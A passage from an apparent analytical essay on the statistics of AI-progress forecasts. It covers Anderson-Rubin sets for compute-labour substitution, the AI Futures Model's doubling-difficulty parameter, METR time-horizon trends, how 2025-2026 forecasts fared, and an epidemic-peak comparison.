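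*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental compute and separates two effects of better software. Better software lets a given amount of compute do more research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction is sensible, but it requires estimating another elasticity from the same short history.

### An Anderson–Rubin set on both sides of the threshold

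Ordinary regression may be biased here because companies choose their inputs. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, their wages and compute budgets both rise, which looks like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used the local wage for skilled workers, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument for the relative price.

The first-stage F falls from 125 in the first specification to 9.9 in the second, which controls for training compute. Much of the instrument's strength in the first specification therefore probably came from the variables all growing together.

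Their published figures are enough to compute an approximate AR set. If the errors in the two stages are uncorrelated, the 95% AR set in the second specification runs from −0.84 to 1.09. It includes 1, which the Wald interval of −0.63 to 0.88 does not. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the AR set would run from −1.29 to 0.78 or from −0.53 to 1.55, depending on the sign of the correlation.

Even these sets are too narrow, because standard errors that allow for dependence within companies are reliable only with many companies. With four, a common rough correction raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors. The squared cutoff, 10.1, then exceeds the first-stage F, so the AR set is unbounded, and if the errors are uncorrelated it contains every number.

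A forecaster could read the set of −0.84 to 1.09 as limiting *σ* to between 0 and 1.09, since negative values make no economic sense. At the bottom of that range, even unlimited AI researchers would add nothing if compute were fixed. At the top, what they could add would have no limit, and *r* would determine whether progress explodes. The forecaster therefore can't tell from these data whether compute will prevent an explosion. A forecaster who still needs a number has to take a distribution from another source, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* does for its own model's parameters.

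In the first specification, the AR set is 2.15 to 3.38, or 1.74 to 3.79 with the higher cutoff. Identification is strong, and both sets lie entirely above 1. As with the Phillips curve, the specifications give conflicting results, since their ordinary 95% sets don't overlap.

### Looking for a better instrument

The local wage's validity as an instrument is also doubtful. Whitfill and Wu argue that local wage trends are unlikely to affect a global company's research technology directly. But an AI boom can raise both skilled wages in San Francisco and the compute budgets of companies there. If the boom directly raised compute per employee by 1.15% for every 1% rise in the relative price of labour caused by local wages, that alone would bring the lower end of the AR set down from 2.15 to 1.

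Other instruments are conceivable, though none looks good on both counts.

| Candidate | Relevance | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Visa lotteries, for wages and headcount | Weak, because they affect few of a company's staff | Good, because chance decides |
| Electricity prices near data centers, for compute prices | Weak, because chips cost far more than power | Fairly good |
| New chip generations, for compute prices | Strong, but nearly the same for every company | Poor, because they also allow larger training runs |
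| Export controls, for compute prices | Strong for DeepSeek only | Poor, because they also push it towards cheaper methods |
| Last year's headcount, for research effort | Strong | Poor, because hiring follows earlier breakthroughs |

The strong candidate instruments are strong because they move with the general growth of the industry, but this also makes them invalid. The Anderson–Rubin test doesn't solve this problem because it protects only against weak instruments.

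Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty with Stockfish, where people may put in more effort when progress looks promising. They found no instrument with enough data whose validity was clearly more plausible than the assumption that effort is unrelated to the errors. Volunteers supply the computers that test changes to the program, and their departures might provide an instrument if someone had recorded them. If some volunteers leave because of hardware failures or power bills, their departures would shift effort for reasons unrelated to chess ideas.

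### The case for experiments inside companies

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistical analysis of existing data. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate, or testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, suggest that companies randomize both labour and compute across teams.

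A compute budget that is assigned at random and enforced by the company meets the validity and relevance conditions for an instrument. If teams lend each other compute, the assigned budget can serve as an instrument for the compute they actually use, and the AR test applies as usual.

Such an experiment would have to change labour drastically to settle the question. In the earlier table, doubling the labour raises research effort by 40% if *σ* is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. The two values differ in how the curve bends, which small changes in labour barely reveal. The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate for the same reason. Suppose the logarithm of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.8. Telling those two elasticities apart with 80% power would take about 580 teams in each group if the experiment multiplied labour by ten, but only about 40 if it multiplied labour by a hundred.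 No company can give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could provide a hundred times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute.

They also propose an even cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help establish the current weight on compute, but would provide little information about *σ* near 1, since no manager can distinguish a 40% gain from a 41% gain.

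Experiments also have limits. Ho and Whitfill point out that few organizations have enough compute for a frontier training run, which is what it takes to test whether a method works at the frontier. A trial of a few months also cannot measure *β*, because software efficiency must rise a lot before ideas become noticeably harder to find. One commenter on their article doubted the whole approach and preferred to study which research tasks AI systems still cannot do, and why.

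For *σ*, though, the case for experiments is strong. Better inference on Whitfill and Wu's panel can widen an interval that was too narrow, but it can't supply the missing series for research compute or show which of the two specifications is right. Better company reporting would also help. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. With that breakdown, Whitfill and Wu could have replaced their assumed one third with the actual figure for each year.

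## Forecasts that rest partly on judgement, and how they have fared

When the data cannot determine a parameter, a forecaster can still choose a value for it. The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI systems might take over AI research, combines fitted trends with many such choices. It was built by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the simulation, only some of the model's parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each publish forecasts using their own values.

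### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The December 2025 version predicts its date in four steps:

1. Relate METR's time horizons to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI could fully automate programming.
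3. Extend the trend to find how much effective compute that horizon requires.
4. Simulate how fast effective compute grows, allowing for limits on chips and staff and for AI's own help with research.

METR's data bear mainly on the current slope of the trend. The forecaster has to judge the required horizon in step 2, and also a parameter *d* that controls the extrapolation in step 3. If the next doubling of the horizon takes a time *D*, and each later doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

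*D*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 1, growth is exponential and *n* doublings take *nD*. If *d* is below 1, the total time never exceeds *D*/(1 − *d*) however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at that time. The figures in the table hold if the next doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily.

| *d* | 10 doublings | 15 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinite horizon |
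|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 months | 60 months | 80 months | never |
| 0.92 | 28 months | 36 months | 41 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 21 months | 24 months | 26 months | 27 months |

In the full simulation, the growth of compute and staff slows in later years, which widens these differences. With the default settings, moving *d* from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen by hand to produce a takeoff in 2027, moving *d* from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR, whose warning about scarce data concerned *d*, calculates that the first Automated Coder could arrive anywhere from 2028 to 2050 depending on this parameter.

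The required horizon matters less if growth is superexponential. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings. If the horizon starts at two hours and a year is 2,000 working hours, the change shortens the forecast by about six months when *d* is 1 and by under three months when *d* is 0.92.

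### Testing the doubling-difficulty parameter

If effective compute grows steadily, the formula above gives the same takeoff curve as before, with a takeoff date of *D*/(1 − *d*). An analyst can therefore test values of *d* on the seven frontier AI models from METR's January 2026 announcement. For each value, the analyst fits the curve's level and takeoff date, then compares the squared errors with those of the best fit.

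The best fit has a *d* of about 0.87 and a sum of squared errors of 3.0. The sum is 3.3 at *d* = 0.92 and 4.6 at *d* = 1, both below the 95% cutoff of about 8.7, as is the sum for every value from roughly 0.63 to 1.15. The test is only approximate and assumes independent normal errors, but no plausible refinement would make seven data points enough to distinguish 0.92 from 1.

The case for a *d* below 1 is therefore theoretical. An AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. The opposing argument is that AI models fail long tasks because errors accumulate. If a model makes a fatal error with probability *ε* at each step, it completes half of the tasks that are about 0.69/*ε* steps long. Halving the error rate doubles this horizon, which stays finite as long as *ε* is above zero. METR's longer tasks both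 have more steps and are harder, so the horizons alone can't show whether the number of steps or the difficulty is the main obstacle.

Clear evidence of curvature would not settle the matter either. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against treating this as a sign of a low *d*. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no theoretical reason to grow superexponentially. Companies had also scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly, and could not keep doing so once it used most of their training compute. With a purely exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When the exponential trend also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

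### How much did the data add to the prior?

A Bayesian forecaster can compare the prior for a parameter with the posterior, the distribution after updating on the data. If the two are nearly the same, the data added almost no information about the parameter, as with Moss's takeoff date.

Suppose a forecaster's prior for *d* has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a 95% range of 0.82 to 1.02. The data from the seven AI models are roughly equivalent to a single measurement of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.09. Combining the two gives a posterior mean of 0.91 and a 95% range of 0.82 to 0.99. If the prior mean had been 1, the posterior mean would have been 0.97, so about three quarters of any change in the prior mean carries over to the posterior mean.

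A posterior can also narrow without the data identifying the parameter. Suppose two unknown quantities have independent priors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the data reveal only their sum. Knowing the sum exactly reduces each standard deviation to 0.71, because a high value of one quantity now implies a low value of the other. More data on the sum cannot reduce it further. A single comparison of prior and posterior would make both quantities look partly measured.

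It is therefore useful to check whether the posterior keeps narrowing as data are added. Under strong identification, four times as much data roughly halves the posterior standard deviation, but in the example of the sum the standard deviation stays at 0.71. Forecasters can't quadruple the number of AI models, but they can run this check on simulated records of increasing length.

Whether to use such a prior depends partly on what the forecast is for. A company or government has to act on some view of *d*, and a confidence set with no upper limit gives it little to plan with. The argument about infinite horizons is information, even though it does not come from METR's chart. Writing a guess down as a parameter also lets other people change it, as they can on the AI Futures Project's website.

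But a prior can also hide how little the data contributed. An ordinary prior gives a finite 95% interval whatever the data are, so by Dufour's result that interval must have poor coverage for some true values. A reader who sees a median of 2030 and a range around it can't tell how much of either comes from METR's measurements. Forecasters could largely solve this by publishing the dates for several fixed values of *d* next to the combined forecast. Readers who disagree about *d* could then use the rest of the work.

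### Uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project stopped relying solely on time horizons in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be, which led to vastly different predictions. The project added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

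Their simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the final figure to 32 adds less than four months, so the threshold matters much less than it does for time horizons.

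The starting value for uplift matters more. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4. If the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

The growth rate is fragile for a similar reason. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. If uplift had really started at 1.1, there would have been 4.9 doublings. If it had started at 1, the initial benefit would have been zero and the growth rate undefined. Because the growth rate depends on a ratio whose denominator may be close to zero, a valid confidence set for it could have no upper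 limit. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos had been ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of deference to colleagues.

They fitted an exponential relationship between revenue and ECI, with revenue growing tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then had to guess how much a leading company would earn once it had an Automated Coder.

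Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave basically the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The methods have some separate sources of error; a badly timed task in METR's suite, for example, has no effect on revenue. But all three feed into the same simulation of effective compute, the same person chose the parameters for each, and both new methods draw heavily on Anthropic. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation's results before setting his uplift parameters. If the errors of three estimates have a correlation of 0.7, averaging them gives only as much precision as 1.25 independent estimates.

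### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

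They then discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because this implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

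This filtering is a form of Bayesian updating, and its result depends on how closely the simulated futures must match the estimate. Suppose, for example, that the earlier distribution of the speed-up had a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3. If that is a 95% interval and AI's share is exactly 80% on a logarithmic scale, combining the earlier distribution with METR's estimate gives a speed-up of about 1.5. Requiring the simulated futures to match 1.7 would treat a noisy estimate as exact, and would make the forecast depend on the far tail of the simulation, whose shape depends largely on judgement.

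An outcome that the simulation gave a 4% chance is some evidence against the simulation itself, much as an empty Anderson–Rubin (AR) set is evidence against a specification. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the parameters and the structure but could not reach strong conclusions. Until someone finds it, forecasts updated within the same simulation may repeat the error.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured the automation of AI research, not progress towards superintelligence. People who expect a long delay between the two usually expect AI systems to lack data from other fields, which METR's estimate does not address. Tadepalli also thought that more compute for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put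 the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

### METR's trend and Cotra's forecast

METR's March 2025 paper estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months and projected a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when METR updated its chart in November 2026, the doubling time was about 3.6 months and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from one hour in February 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been about eight hours by then, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about five. At the newer pace, a one-month horizon would arrive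 in mid-2027.

An AR test of the slope would not have prevented this error. The slope was strongly identified, but growth then departed from it, and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months is far below METR's interval for the period since 2019. If the slope is estimated from only the four of the seven frontier AI models that were out by March 2025, it is 2.5 standard errors from zero. That is below the cutoff of 4.3, so the set of crossing dates has no upper limit. The test would have given a warning only if the older AI models were left out, and the warning would not have shown whether progress would be faster or slower.

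By January 2026 all seven were available. They give these predictions for a November 2026 horizon:

| Curve | Best estimate | 95% interval for the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32 hours | 6 to 165 hours |
| Quadratic | 600 hours | 14 to 25,000 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the straight line did well and the quadratic's best estimate was far too high. The quadratic's enormous interval was a good reason not to use that estimate, but an analyst who also took it as a reason to expect the straight line to fail would have been wrong.

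In the same month, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate was wide enough to justify a smaller revision. The figure reported in November is at the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. It is too early to say which forecast was better, because later releases may still pass 100 hours and METR has changed its tasks since the forecasts were made.

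### Halfway between two trends

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast that METR's 80% horizon would be six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. Most forecasters had expected three hours, which AI models reached in April.

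Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or revert to the older trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, which can be a sensible average even if neither trend would lead to that outcome. Test inversion can produce a confidence set in two pieces, which would represent this uncertainty better than one interval, but only if the specification allowed for both trends.

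The same uncertainty affected many other forecasts, so a long list of misses provides little independent evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of these misses. Some people who think human-level AI is far off expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that benchmarks mean much, so a high score does not refute their view.

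Forecasters also misjudged how much the kind of task matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a 50% horizon about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's suite. The forecaster had expected it to be four times as long. The difference is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at four months per doubling, and a confidence set computed from METR's tasks would not have included this difference.

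### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also compares the actual pace of progress with the pace in its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, though the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. At that pace, the takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

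| Measure | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of prediction | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of all individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of all individual predictions | 84% |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 66% |
| 80% time horizon, against a corrected path | 104% |
| Uplift in AI software research | 17% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. The two results for time horizons differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The low figure for uplift comes from the blog Second Thoughts, which objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they have since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, so even the baseline was a matter of judgement.

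Other comparisons widen the range, from ahead of schedule to far behind, depending on the proxy. *Checking in on AI-2027* found events only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025, and Todd notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. But Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

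### Medians that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year. In August 2025, Greenblatt also became more doubtful about full automation before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

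In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for an Automated Coder and 2031 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the Automated Coder medians to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. By November 2026 both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, about four years earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast eleven months before.

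The move to later dates in December came mostly from changes to the simulation. With Lifland's settings, the date for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder moved about five years later. Two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that milestone, partly because the earlier version had implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experimental compute, and new parameter estimates added about a year each. No confidence set for METR's trend would have covered these changes, because they concern what happens to the trend once AI starts to help with research.

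A forecast can move a lot without having been badly made. A forecaster with a wide distribution should expect to revise it substantially when good evidence arrives, and Lifland's 80% range in December 2025 ran from 2027 to 2085. But someone who saw only the medians would have underestimated how easily they could move.

The oldest forecast here, made by Cotra in 2020, put transformative AI at around 2050. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well but algorithmic progress badly. Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years. The 30% estimate came mainly from one paper on an image-recognition benchmark, where the easy improvements had already been made. An AR set for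 progress on that benchmark could have been narrow and correct. Cotra had, however, warned that algorithmic progress was the least certain part of the forecast, a judgement that the test could not have supplied.

These outcomes are too few to measure how well any method works. Telling a procedure with 95% coverage from one with 80% coverage takes about 33 independent forecasts, at a 5% significance level and with 80% power. This section describes fewer forecasts than that, and many are not independent because they depend on whether growth since 2024 would continue. None of the dates forecast for automated research or superintelligence has arrived.

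### Predicting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists have far more experience of predicting when exponential growth will end. In a simple epidemic without countermeasures, infections at first grow at the rate *β* − *γ*, where *β* is the rate at which infected people infect others and *γ* is the rate at which they recover. Epidemiologists can estimate this difference from early case counts, but the share of the population that has caught the disease by the peak depends on the ratio of the two rates. Early growth is the same with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day as with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but infections peak when two thirds of the population have caught the disease in the first case and one third in the second.

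In 2020 Mario Castro and three colleagues studied this problem with data from the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They added confinement to the standard equations and found that a lockdown below a certain strictness slows the epidemic without ending its growth. In their first example, infections keep rising if 37% of people still circulate and fall if 30% do. A Bayesian fit to the early Spanish data could not determine the date of the peak or whether the measures were strong enough to produce one. Predictions were reliable for a short time, then the possible paths diverged very quickly. This also happened with error-free artificial data, and more data did not necessarily help.

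The threshold resembles the one for the returns to AI research, where a small difference in a poorly measured quantity determines whether progress accelerates or slows. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to identify such a turning point in AI by fitting an S-curve to METR's time horizons, but growth has not slowed since.

AI forecasts differ from epidemic forecasts in two ways that limit the comparison. First, the population limits how many people an epidemic can infect, and earlier outbreaks help to estimate the recovery rate, whereas nobody knows the ceiling for AI capabilities or has seen one reached. Second, the same uncertainty about the ceiling makes the timing more uncertain for AI, because its doublings take longer. Doubling the ceiling of an S-curve delays its midpoint by one doubling time, so if the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the midpoint is uncertain by about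 ten doubling times. That is a month for an epidemic that doubles every three days, but more than three years for AI time horizons that double every four months.
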